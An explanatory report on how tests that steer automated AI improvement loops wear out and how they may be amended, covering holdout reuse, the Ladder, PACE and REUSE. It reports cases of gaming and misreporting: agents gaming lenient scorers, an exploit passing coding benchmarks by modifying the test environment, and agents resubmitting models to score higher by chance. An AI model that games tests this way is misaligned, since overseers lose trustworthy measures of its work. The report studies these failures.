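# Revising the tests that steer automated AI improvement

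## The parts of an automated improvement loop and what it means to revise its tests

An automated improvement loop repeats three steps: software proposes changes to an AI system, a test scores the changed versions, and a rule determines which to keep. The changes can affect almost any part of the system, including the prompt (the written instructions that steer a language model), the code around the model, the tools it can call, and the model's own parameters. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement when the system also revises the procedure that produces its later changes. Some results of these loops are already in industrial use. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) mention in *Veritas* that Google's production infrastructure now runs scheduling rules discovered by AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better programs.

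A loop has no evidence of success apart from its test, so if the test has a flaw, the loop will favour versions that exploit it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, treats every loop as a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment, and treats the quality of that signal as the limit on what the loop can achieve. If a loop runs long enough, someone will want to change its test while it is still in use. Such a change, called an amendment, affects which versions survive, just as a change to the system does.

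### One turn of the loop

In a made-up case, a company has a program that reads invoices and records the supplier, the date and the amount due. An AI agent edits the program, and 200 invoices with known answers serve as the test. The current version, called the incumbent, gets 140 of them right.

The agent is the proposer. It studies the code and some past failures, then writes a changed version, called the candidate, that handles dates in day-month order. The evaluator, here a script, runs the candidate on the 200 invoices, compares the output with an answer key, and counts 146 right. The promotion rule says that a candidate replaces the incumbent if it gets at least five more right, so this one does, and the next round starts from it. *Rehearse* (2026) describes the plain research version in the same terms, as proposing a modification, running a full training job, and keeping the change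 if the metric improves.

Real systems add steps. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, put a diagnosis stage before the proposal. Nakajima (2026), in *Regimes*, built a loop that repairs an agent answering questions about long chat histories. The loop sorts the agent's failures by cause, has a language model write a repair for the most common cause it can address, and puts the repair through a code check, a trial run and two rounds of scoring. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, keep no single incumbent. Their loop stores every working variant in an archive and picks the next round's parents from that archive, favouring high scorers with few offspring.

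Those six extra invoices may not be a real gain. A worthless edit that flipped 26 outcomes at random would still come out six or more ahead about one time in six. If the proposer submits eight such edits in a round and the rule takes the best, about three rounds in four will produce an apparent winner. Keeping a candidate that is no better than the incumbent on the tasks the test represents is called a false promotion.

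### Development, held-out and audit data

The proposer needs data to learn from, but it can overfit to whatever it studies, so a careful loop splits its data. The proposer may freely read the development data, including the failures, but not the held-out set that the promotion rule uses (the 200 in the invoice case). In one of Nakajima's runs, an apparent gain of 0.18 on the development questions shrank to 0.04 on held-out ones.

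An audit set is more isolated than a held-out set, because nothing in the loop depends on it and the owners read its results only after the run. If an owner sees the audit result and restarts the loop with new settings, the audit set becomes another held-out set. For tests that rely on an AI judge, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends reporting final results with a different judge from the one that drove the updates, because the system will probably have adapted to the first judge's biases.

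The names vary from paper to paper. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses "held-out" only for what this report calls the audit set.

| Role | Sun and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, *Veritas* | Zhang and colleagues, *Hyperagents* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development data | training and development sets | fit tasks | training tasks |
| Held-out set | evaluation set | validation tasks | validation tasks, where they exist |
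| Audit set | held-out set | test tasks | test tasks |

The qualification in the last column matters because the *Hyperagents* loop had no validation tasks for coding and robotics, so it selected parents by their scores on the training tasks. The *Veritas* loop, which improves a system for writing automatic checks, was stricter. It ran 32 rounds with one proposed edit each and promoted four of those edits.

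### How a test wears out

Suppose that 30 of the 200 invoices come from one supplier with an odd layout, a far larger share than among the invoices the company actually receives. Edits that suit this layout will be promoted more often than they deserve, and the next proposals will build on a program that already contains them. After a hundred rounds, the program fits these 200 invoices better than it fits invoices in general, even though the proposer never saw any of them. This is called adaptive overfitting. The program gradually fits the chance features of one test set because later candidates depend on earlier results from that set. Sun and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary luck, which would cause some false promotions even if every round used fresh items. They add that withholding the scores does not remove adaptive overfitting, because each promotion decision reveals a little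 information about the set.

In their experiment, a small language model spent 200 rounds adjusting a program that classifies forest cover, using the same evaluation set in every round. The experimenters then checked each promotion on 50,000 examples that no method had used. With 2,000 evaluation examples, a rule that takes the best of up to eight candidates made 75 false promotions over 30 runs, nearly one in five of its promotions. The worst rule's rate was 20.7%. These figures mix overfitting with luck. The simple rule still ended with a true gain of about seven percentage points, so the loop improved overall even though its owners could not trust any single promotion.

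Evidence from image recognition is milder. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two standard picture collections, accuracy was 3–15% lower on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% lower on ImageNet. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of that drop to differences between the old and new pictures rather than adaptive overfitting. It adds that no earlier study had isolated the effect of such overfitting when every competing model is tuned on the test set.

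Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," concerns a different failure. Suppose the invoice script checks only the amount due, which is nearly always the largest number on the page. A program that copies the largest number will then score well without identifying which number is the amount due. Fresh invoices expose adaptive overfitting but not this failure, because 2,000 new ones checked by the same script would produce the same inflated score.

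Gaming means raising the score, or getting the test changed so that the score rises, without the improvement that the test exists to detect. It requires no intent, only a search that is good at finding high scores. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent whose proposers gamed lenient scorers four times, usually within a single iteration. As a partial guard, that system holds the result for human review when an edit to its own prompts or tools produces a very large gain. *Veritas* reports that an exploit scored 100% on three well-known coding benchmarks without solving any task, because the tests ran in an environment that the agent could modify.

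### Three kinds of amendment, and changes to the promotion rule

Correcting a faulty item means fixing its answer without changing the question. The answer key for invoice 57 contains a typo, so every version that reads the page correctly fails that item until the owner fixes the key. Even after experts screened one coding benchmark, 26 of its 500 tasks still had tests that accepted wrong solutions. A fault can also affect the whole score. In one of Ganesan's fully automatic runs, an agent wrote a score that rewarded changes in the wrong direction, and none of the system's checks caught the error.

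Replenishing a used-up test set means drawing 200 new invoices from the same stream of post. This is the natural remedy for adaptive overfitting, and the promotion rule in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) makes it necessary by rejecting any change supported only by a stale test suite. But it is hard to get new items of the same kind as the old ones. The people who rebuilt CIFAR-10 tried to match the original collection process and still ended up with a different test.

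Redefining what the test measures is the largest step. The company decides that the program must also flag likely fraud, or that the right amount in the wrong currency now counts as a failure. Scores from before and after then measure different things. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) notes that a stricter judge may assign higher risk to a system that has not changed. *Penumbra* (2026) gives a measured example. Its loop set a generator against an evaluator of regulatory obligations for five rounds and patched the evaluator's checklists between rounds, on 10 of 11 obligations. The generator's outputs seemed to become harder to catch. Under criteria frozen at round one, however, detection rose from 0.867 to 0.931, so the outputs had become easier to catch and only seemed harder because the criteria had widened. The patching procedure did not check whether a miss was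 caused by the criteria or by the obligation itself.

These kinds of amendment can be hard to tell apart. A change to whether "amount due" includes a late fee may look to one reader like a correction to the answer key and to another like a new requirement. The label matters because a redefinition needs more authority than fixing a typo. Pu and colleagues hold that changes to behavioural requirements need authorisation and fresh assessment, and that better task scores alone do not justify relaxing those requirements.

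An owner can also leave every item as it is and change the promotion rule. Lowering the bar from five extra invoices to two would let in more candidates, good and bad. Counting large invoices double would favour a different set of edits. Nakajima's loop promoted any repair that did not lower the held-out score. That bar turned out to be too low, because it admitted changes within the range of noise. One of five runs finished only 0.01 ahead, against 0.05 to 0.10 in the others. Ganesan's system rejects any candidate that costs more than one and a half times as much as the incumbent, and for that reason it rejected a playbook it had written for itself. A looser limit might have reversed that decision without any change to the tasks.

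*Hyperagents* let agents rewrite a related rule, the one that picks parents from the archive. With the agents' rules, test performance averaged 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the hand-made rule. Each method was run five times, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

### Who knows the faults, and who gains from the change

The central difficulty with amendments is that those who best know what is wrong with a test often gain from changing it. An agent that has worked through hundreds of failed development invoices will be the first to find that the script rejects "1.200,00" where the key has "1,200.00", and the engineer who built the program will probably be second. Both are right about the fault, but both also do better if the script becomes more lenient.

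Honest reviewers can still inflate the score, even if each correction they make is sound. If they look for errors only among failures, they will find only errors that lowered the score. They will miss the invoices that the script wrongly passed, because nobody complains about those.

Some designs let the same proposer revise both the agent and its tests. *Verify by Doing* (2026) includes a prompt for a "joint editor", which lets one proposer change any subset of the instructions, grading criteria and skills of the acting agent and its evaluator to carry out a single idea for improvement. If both change and the score rises, no one can tell from the score alone which change raised it. By contrast, in every experiment in *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues prevented the agents from changing their evaluation, for stability and safety, but they note that the system therefore cannot fully modify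 itself. Ganesan lets the agent edit whatever it could legitimately want to change, except anything that would let it change its own grade.

That rule restrains the agent but not the owner, who also has an interest in the outcome. In most of the Infinity Machine campaigns, Ganesan chose the problem, wrote the test, fixed bugs in the protected part of the system and reported the results.

An amendment is legitimate if it is made by an authorised route and for a reason that would hold whichever candidate it helped. Both conditions are necessary. The typing error on invoice 57 is an error no matter who benefits, but a proposer that corrects it in the answer key without authorisation still breaks the rules. A manager with full authority might drop all handwritten invoices as "unrepresentative" the day after a favoured candidate fails on them. If the manager would have kept them had the candidate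 passed, the amendment is not legitimate.

Motives are hard to inspect, so three checks on matters of record stand in for them.

- Who proposed the amendment, and would they gain from it? Pu and colleagues allow a candidate to propose a new safeguard but not to be its sole approver.
- What had they seen? A proposal written before any candidate has a score deserves more trust than one from somebody who has just read the list of failed items.
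- Which decisions does it apply to? An amendment that takes effect from the next round is less suspect than one that rescues a candidate already rejected, and it should bind incumbent and candidate alike.

### Five views and three questions

Five views compete on how to handle amendments.

- Fix the test and the promotion rule before the first round and leave them alone until the run ends.
- Keep the test, but tell the proposer so little about its results that the search can hardly adapt to it, as Sun and colleagues do by returning only the promotion decision.
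- Let the evaluator improve automatically, but only at the boundaries between epochs (stretches during which it may not change) and only against an anchor, a trusted outside reference; *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) uses human grades of olympiad proofs for this, and *VeriEvolve* (2026) finds some such outside check behind each of the changing evaluators it reviews.
- Give people outside the loop the power to approve or refuse each amendment, with a record of what changed and why.
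- Entrench the amendment rule itself, so that neither the loop nor its owners can easily rewrite the terms on which tests change.

They disagree about three questions of fact: how quickly a fixed test stops measuring progress under heavy use, whether a revision can be trusted if it was prompted by results, and whether scores from before and after a revision are still comparable.

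## The case for fixing the test for the whole run

Comparing a candidate's score with the incumbent's shows which is better only if both scores come from the same test. On this view, the owner should settle the items, the answer key, the scoring code and the promotion rule before the first round and keep them unchanged until the run ends. If the invoice company rewrites its test after round 40, a rise from 146 to 151 in round 41 may reflect a better program or an easier test. The *Penumbra* loop had this problem, and only its frozen criteria resolved it.

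The other argument concerns incentives. The agent, the engineer and the owner can all gain from a more lenient test, so somebody has to judge each amendment they propose. If amendments are banned, nobody has to decide whether the manager who wants to drop handwritten invoices is sincere. The ban also blocks honest corrections, but many errors in a test equally affect the two versions being compared. The typo on invoice 57, for example, seldom changes which one scores higher.

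Having no agreed test is worse. O'Reilly published one user's account of having agents rewrite 15 reusable prompt templates with no target score. The agents rewrote 13, and three of those got worse. In one case, the agent had removed a question to the user because nobody had written down what it was for. The user caught all three only by reading the results.

### Autoresearch: one editable file and one number

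In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, gave a coding agent a small but working setup for training a language model and let it experiment overnight. The project, *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), drew wide attention.

The agent may change anything in `train.py`, which contains the model and the training procedure. The data preparation and scoring code is in `prepare.py`, which Karpathy marks "do not modify" in his notes. The human edits `program.md`, which contains the agent's instructions, and can therefore redirect the search without changing the scoring code.

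In each round the agent changes `train.py`, trains the model for five minutes and checks one number, the model's bits per byte on validation text. This is roughly how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not trained on, so lower is better. The agent keeps the change if the number improves and otherwise reverts it. Karpathy chose this measure because it does not depend on the model's vocabulary size, which lets him compare different designs fairly.

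The five-minute limit is as much a part of the test as the scoring code. A larger model has to make up for its extra computation within those five minutes. The limit makes all runs on one machine comparable and allows about 12 experiments an hour, but Karpathy notes that results from different hardware are not comparable. For small computers, he suggests that owners choose before they start to score on much less text, which saves time but presumably makes the score noisier.

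*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 improvements. Together, the 20 changes sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. *Auto-research* (adlrocha) describes a 10.5-hour session that improved the score by 2.82%. The largest gain came from halving the batch size (the amount of data the model processes before each update).

All of these decisions relied on the same validation text. VentureBeat reports that a user asked Karpathy in the project's public discussion whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. The result on the larger model is somewhat reassuring, because a change that only suited the quirks of one text at one model size would be unlikely to speed up training at another. Karpathy proposes the same kind of check for big laboratories, where agents would tune small models and then,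 as Kahn quotes him, "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales".

Other parts of an experiment can change even when the scorer is fixed. The user in the O'Reilly account also ran autoresearch for 40 experiments, of which the agent kept nine, discarded 28 and crashed three. A linter, a program that tidies code, was changing one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 every time the agent saved its file, so the scores were accurate but for experiments the agent had not chosen. The user lost about four hours of computing, and the remedy was a short check before each run that the file was intact.

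### Ten alignment failures and the tests people chose for them

Honesty is harder to define than bits per byte. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied fixed tests to ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, sycophancy (caving in to a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the material a model is processing). The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

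For each failure, the researchers picked three to five target benchmarks, accepting each one only after reading about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open model. Each time an agent proposed a training method, a monitoring model checked its code for forbidden shortcuts, and the small model trained with the method for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate evaluator returned the scores. The agents knew the target benchmarks and their scores on each, but never saw the test items.

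The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no gain. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%.

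The researchers also used two checks that were not part of the target. They kept one benchmark for each failure under a user account that the agents could not read, and used these benchmarks to choose among the leading methods. They then ran Petri, an audit in which an AI model invents new scenarios and a judge rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10. They did not use Petri's results to select methods, so it was an independent check on the winners.

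Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for exploiting a flawed reward), with 82% for deception. For all ten failures, the method that did best on the target benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark. The selected methods did better under Petri in almost every comparison, and they still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Fixed tests had therefore guided searches of 44 to 221 methods towards improvements that also appeared outside those tests.

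Much of this depended on how broad the test was. When Chen and colleagues gave a team only one prompt-injection benchmark, the team's winner closed 70.9% of the gap there but scored −11.9% and 2.0% on two others. Three larger runs on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) had similar results, with average changes on the unseen benchmarks within 0.03 of zero. The tests had been too narrow from the start; the agents could not have memorised the items. The researchers say it is hard to know in advance which benchmark will lead to general improvement, which is a problem for anyone who can choose only once.

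Improvements late in a climb also seem to be worth less than early ones. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7 under Petri, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the ranking lowered the score to 2.5, and the winner lowered it to 2.1. For deception, the middle method scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference well within the noise. The researchers audited only four methods for each failure, so they could not tell whether the gains had stopped or just slowed.

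A frozen test also doesn't stop an agent from taking it repeatedly. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure.

### What theory fears from reuse, and what studies have found

The theoretical worry is easy to put into numbers. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a standard result from the study of adaptive data analysis. Suppose a search can end in any of M models, and that the list of possible endings does not depend on the test's n items. With probability 1 − δ, the measured accuracy of every model on the list is then within

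√( ln(2M/δ) / 2n )

of its true accuracy. For 700 models written down in advance, 5,000 items and 95% confidence, the margin is about 3.2 percentage points.

A loop generates its candidates as it runs. If each proposal can depend on whether every earlier one succeeded, 700 yes-or-no answers allow 2^700 different histories, each of which could lead to a different final model. The margin then grows to about 22 points, which is larger than most reported gains. This is a worst-case bound, and the actual error may be smaller.

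In practice the damage has usually been much smaller. The best-known evidence comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), for which Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. Accuracy fell on the new pictures, but Bertran and colleagues stress that improvements on the old sets largely carried over. If those improvements had come mostly from fitting quirks of the old test sets, they should have disappeared on the new ones.

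Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues, also in 2019, looked at more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. Entrants can watch a public leaderboard during a competition, but the final ranking uses separate data. The researchers compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

One proposed explanation is that the models people submit tend to make very similar predictions, so a thousand of them overfit a test much less than a thousand unrelated models would. Another is that a test is harder to overfit when its questions have many possible answers instead of two.

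Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has studied leaderboards for more than a decade, argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that benchmarks preserve the ranking of models, but that their absolute scores are much less dependable. This supports using a fixed test, because a promotion rule depends only on which of two versions is better. However, the rankings that survived in these studies covered models that differed considerably. A candidate and its incumbent may differ by a single edit, and rankings are least reliable when the gap is that small.

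### Can a fresh agent repeat the result from a short note?

The 2019 studies were about people, who try ideas far more slowly than agents do. Bertran and colleagues tested agents directly, using instructions headed "autoresearch" and the same division between an editable training file and a read-only preparation file. They hypothesize that successful machine-learning strategies are highly compressible. A researcher may see hundreds of scores, but the winning strategy can usually be described as a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, a learning rate and a batch size, which leaves little room for information about the chance features of one test set.

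Agents make it possible to test this, because a new agent remembers nothing of an earlier run. The experiment had three roles, all played by Claude Opus models:

- The explorer improved a model for up to several hundred rounds, seeing only its score on a validation set.
- The compressor read the explorer's records and wrote a note of at most 64 or 32 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one).
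- The reproducer received the note and the training data, with no access to the validation set or the explorer's code, and trained a model of its own.

If the explorer's gains came from quirks of the validation set, the reproducer should lose them. The researchers tested this on eight tasks, including image recognition, language modelling and predicting income from census data. They counted a reproduction as successful if its validation result was at most 5% worse than the explorer's in relative terms.

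With 32 tokens, the reproducers succeeded at 38 of the 41 points where the explorer had reached a new best. The three failures were in image recognition, two on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10. On one language-modelling task, a strategy with about 30 non-default choices could still be reproduced from a 16-token note, but not from an eight-token one. Reproducers given an empty note did about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the notes contained useful information. More directly, on all eight tasks the explorers' results on the validation set stayed close to their results on data they had never been scored on during the search.

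The researchers also gave some explorers only one bit of feedback after each attempt, indicating whether it had improved. On all eight tasks, these explorers matched or slightly beat the ones that saw full scores. On the five classification tasks, with at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, the researchers could guarantee accuracy to within 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points.

They then tried to make the method fail by letting explorers read the validation data, telling them to maximise the validation score at all costs, and, for several tasks, shrinking the validation set or adding wrong labels. Of 102 new best results, 38 looked more than 10% better on validation data than on unseen data. Reproducers working from 128-token notes could not match any of these 38, and they also failed to match six of the other 64. An owner could use the same reproduction procedure to screen a winning result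 before trusting it.

I would not stretch these results to every loop with a fixed test, and neither does the formal theory.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation items, the guarantee for a 32-token note is about 20 points, hardly better than the 22 above. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose, because it treats every string of 32 tokens as equally likely. The bound also covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. If Claude had already seen some of the validation data during training, information could have reached the reproducer without passing through the note.

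The 5% tolerance is generous too. It allows the copy of a model that is 94% accurate to fall to about 89%, while promotions often depend on much smaller differences. The experiment therefore provides more support for the overall strategy than for any single step towards it. This fits the forest-cover experiment of Sun and colleagues, where the program improved despite many false promotions.

The number of test items also matters. The validation sets for the seven tasks other than language modelling had between 5,000 and 50,000 items, while the benchmarks in the alignment study averaged about 200. With 200 items, the margin of error is almost ten points even for a single model chosen in advance.

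### Errors that stay in the test, and the cost of starting again

The main objection is that fixing a test also fixes its errors. A wrong answer key may hurt all versions equally, but the search can exploit a check that accepts bad work. The flawed invoice script, for example, will keep rewarding programs that copy the largest number until the run ends.

In the alignment study, for example, Chen and colleagues used one fixed check, which included 200 instruction-following prompts, to test whether methods damaged a model's general abilities. The check rejected a method only if the confidence interval for its score lay entirely below the untrained model's, so drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points could pass. Instruction-following fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and all ten passed. The researchers say that the check rules out a collapse but does not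 show that abilities are unchanged. An owner who noticed this halfway through a run could not tighten the check without breaking the rule that the test stays fixed for the whole run.

If the test proves flawed, the usual proposal is to end the run, repair the test and start a new run. Each run then uses a single test, so every comparison within it remains valid.

Repeating a small loop can be cheap. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running one agent at about $4 an hour, so five agents for 48 hours cost around $960, plus the GPUs. The human work is harder to speed up. Checking four to six new benchmarks, at about 50 examples and responses each, means reading 200 to 300 of them, and more if some benchmarks turn out to be unsuitable. Larger runs also take longer to repeat. The same researchers spent a week on each of two models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, using 12 agents each time.

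Revising the test mid-run also puts earlier decisions in doubt. In Karpathy's case, retesting the 20 kept changes one at a time would take 100 minutes. But a faulty test may also have rejected good ideas, and retesting the other 680 would take about 57 hours, longer than the original two days. The owner also has to choose where to restart. Going back to the original program discards real gains, while continuing from the latest accepted version keeps any changes that were accepted only because the test was faulty.

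Restarting also leaves open who may end a run. The manager who cannot drop handwritten invoices could stop the run the day after a favoured candidate fails, then leave the invoices out of the next test. To prevent this, the owner has to set the length of the run, or the grounds for ending it early, before any results come in. Similarly, Bertran and colleagues' one-bit guarantee no longer holds if somebody chooses the limits on attempts and improvements after seeing how the run went.

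## The case for limiting what the test reveals

A held-out set can give only a limited number of reliable results, because each result shapes later proposals. Supporters of limits would therefore keep the test but reveal as little as possible to the proposer each round. They would also require more evidence for a promotion as the run goes on, and the owner would replace the items once they can no longer detect gains of a useful size. The owner would set all these terms before the first round.

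A company that simply freezes its 200 invoices has no fixed date for replacing them, so either they stay in use too long or someone decides when to replace them. With rationing, the date is set by a formula, so the manager who dislikes handwritten invoices can't bring it forward.

Reuse did little harm to the overall rankings in the ImageNet and Kaggle studies. The newer methods here are designed to protect each promotion, and as a result they reject some real improvements. How many they reject depends heavily on the size of the set.

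### The reusable holdout

The idea is about a decade older than today's agent loops. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, asked how an analyst could keep consulting one held-out set without overfitting to it. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the set. Applied to the invoice program, it would work like this:

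1. The proposer measures a candidate on the development invoices and gets, say, 78%.
2. The algorithm compares that figure with the candidate's accuracy on the held-out invoices, which the proposer cannot see.
3. If the two are close, the algorithm confirms the 78% and reveals nothing else.
4. If they are far apart, the candidate has overfitted the development data. The algorithm returns a score with a calibrated amount of random noise added, and charges the answer to a budget.

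Confirmations use up little of the test set's capacity, so the number of questions the set can answer grows exponentially with its size, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than the square of the size. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing individual records. If no single invoice can noticeably change the answers, the proposer can't learn the quirks of particular invoices from them.

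Dwork and colleagues also give a simpler argument, which most of the later work builds on. If everything the analyst has learned from the set fits into k bits, the analyst could have learned at most 2^k different things, so it is enough to make a misleading result very unlikely in each of those cases.

This reasoning gave a margin of 22 points for 700 yes-or-no answers on a 5,000-item test. But most answers in a real loop are "no". If the owner caps the run at 20 promotions, the number of improvements Karpathy's agent found in 700 experiments, the number of possible histories falls from 2^700 to about 2^128, and the margin falls to just under 10 points. That is still wide, but the proposer still gets all 700 answers. The margin shrinks because a long string of rejections carries little information.

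### The Ladder

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) applied this thinking to machine-learning competitions, where participants repeatedly submit models and watch a public leaderboard. The Ladder uses error rates, so lower is better, and the organiser chooses a step size in advance. Suppose the best announced error so far is 0.30 and the step is 0.05.

1. A participant submits a model, and the algorithm measures its error on the hidden test set.
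2. If the error beats the best so far by more than the step, which here means that it is below 0.25, the algorithm announces it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. An error of 0.24 appears as 0.25, and that becomes the new best.
3. Otherwise the algorithm repeats the old figure, 0.30. A participant with an error of 0.27 gets the same reply as one with 0.45.

The proof again counts histories. An error rate can't go below zero, so it can fall by a step of η only about 1/η times, and a list of when those falls came and where they ended describes everything the participants learned. A larger step allows fewer histories, which reduces the statistical margin, roughly √(1/(ηn)) for n items. But it also makes the announced figures coarser, by up to η. The two errors balance when η is about n^(−1/3). The leaderboard's error, meaning the gap between the announced best and the true error rate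 of the best model so far, is then also at most about n^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors.

With that exponent, halving the bound takes eight times as many items, compared with four times for models chosen in advance. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) added random noise to the comparisons and improved the rate to n^(−0.4), so halving the bound takes between five and six times as many items. Improving the rate further looks hard, because it would also bring progress on the general problem of answering adaptive questions, where researchers had been stuck for years.

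Blum and Hardt tested their method, the Ladder, with an attack that requires no skill. The attacker submits random answers, keeps the submissions that scored better than a coin toss, and combines them by majority vote on each item. The combined answers are still no better than chance on new data. On 4,000 hidden labels, however, a leaderboard like Kaggle's scored them far too high, while the Ladder's scores stayed within the range expected from chance. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. Honest participants therefore lost little, although that competition had seen little overfitting to begin with.

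Someone who consults the held-out set only to see whether a new model scores well above the old best is already behaving much like the Ladder algorithm. Blum and Hardt suggest that this may explain why reusing the set is so often harmless.

The Ladder keeps one announced score roughly accurate, but an improvement loop needs a promotion rule that determines whether a particular candidate beats the incumbent. Few single edits would raise the score enough to clear a five-point step.

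### PACE: betting on the candidate

Comparing two versions item by item is far more sensitive than comparing their total scores, because it ignores items that both get right or both get wrong. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, June 2026) bases a promotion rule on such paired comparisons.

Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and goes through the test items in turn. Whenever the two versions disagree, the gambler bets a fixed fraction λ of the money on the candidate being the one that is right. If E is the money so far, and w is 1 when the candidate wins and 0 when the incumbent does, each disagreement changes the money as follows:

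E ← E × (1 + λ(2w − 1))

With λ = 0.5, a win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α by Ville's inequality, a standard result. For α = 0.05, the rule promotes the candidate when E reaches 20. Eight straight wins are enough, because 1.5^8 is 25.6, while seven give only 17.1. With one loss along the way, it takes ten wins.

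The owner can check E after every item and stop as soon as it reaches 20. Doing that with an ordinary significance test would inflate the error rate.

Suppose the invoice candidate, which was six ahead, had won 16 disagreements and lost 10. It would finish with E = 0.64, and it could earn promotion only if the wins were bunched near the start. With λ = 0.5, E tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than about 63% of the disagreements. A candidate with a real but narrow advantage may therefore never reach 20, however many items the owner has. With a smaller bet, the test would detect narrower advantages but take longer to confirm obvious ones.

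ZayxShawn tested PACE on prompt edits for small Qwen2.5 models that solve school arithmetic problems. The test reused 40 problems to decide which edits to keep and used 120 fresh ones to check those decisions. In one set-up, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so each run had one large improvement to find. The greedy rule, which keeps any change that raises the score, promoted about three edits per run, and 30–42% of those promotions were false. PACE promoted only the real improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations.

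The two rules reached the same accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. For the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points with little variation between runs, while the greedy rule gained 54 points with a lot of variation. Each rule had five runs, so the difference could be chance.

The other set-up had no large improvement to find, and the models' answers varied randomly from one attempt to the next. The greedy rule still made 13 to 21 promotions per run, at least 72% of them false, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE made fewer than one promotion per run. It behaved similarly on a second set of arithmetic problems and on multiple-choice science questions.

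This is good evidence for using some statistical test, but weaker evidence for using PACE. A plain paired test on a fixed number of items did as well as PACE when there was a large improvement to find, and nearly as well when there was not. PACE also missed part of a smaller gain. When ZayxShawn weakened the harmful instruction, the greedy rule gained 18 points and PACE gained 14.

The more serious limit is that PACE's guarantee covers one candidate at a time. If a loop tests eight candidates in each of 200 rounds, and every candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, about 80 of the 1,600 could still pass at the 5% level. The guarantee also assumes that a candidate with no real advantage has even odds of winning each item on which it and the incumbent disagree. That assumption may fail when earlier results on the same items have already shaped the candidate. ZayxShawn treats whether it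 holds as an empirical question and does not claim a proof.

### REUSE: counting every possible run

In September 2026, Sun and colleagues proposed a rule called REUSE, which guarantees with 95% probability that all the promotions in a run are real improvements.

They trace false promotions to three sources: picking the best of several candidates, testing over repeated rounds, and the dependence of later candidates on earlier results. Standard corrections for multiple testing account for the first two but not the third, because they assume that nobody used the test set to design the candidates.

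The guarantee rests on two assumptions:

- The owner draws the evaluation set independently of the starting system, the development data and everything else that shapes the search. A public benchmark that the proposer's underlying model saw in training would probably fail this condition.
- After that, the set influences the search only through the promotion decisions. The proposer learns which candidate won, if any, and never sees a score from the set.

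Under these assumptions, the possible courses of the run are in effect fixed before it starts. With eight candidates, round 1 has nine possible outcomes, since either one of the eight wins or none does. Each outcome leads to one set of proposals for round 2, and those proposals would be the same whichever items the owner had drawn. Every comparison on every branch is therefore an ordinary test of a candidate fixed in advance. REUSE divides the 5% among all the comparisons, including those on branches the run never takes.

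In round t, after p promotions and with K candidates per round, each comparison may use an error allowance of

δ = α / [ t(t+1) × (p+1)(p+2) × C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1) ]

C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to place p promotions among the earlier rounds. K^p is the number of possible sequences of winning candidates, and another factor of K covers the candidates now waiting. The other two terms grow just fast enough to keep the total over all rounds and branches within α.

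Each comparison is a sign test on only the items where the versions disagree. It computes the chance that a fair coin would favour the candidate at least as often. For 16 wins out of 26, that chance is about one in six. In round 1 with eight candidates, δ is 0.16%, and REUSE allocates half of that to the sign test and half to a lower bound for the size of the gain. The invoice candidate would need at least 22 wins out of 26 to be promoted.

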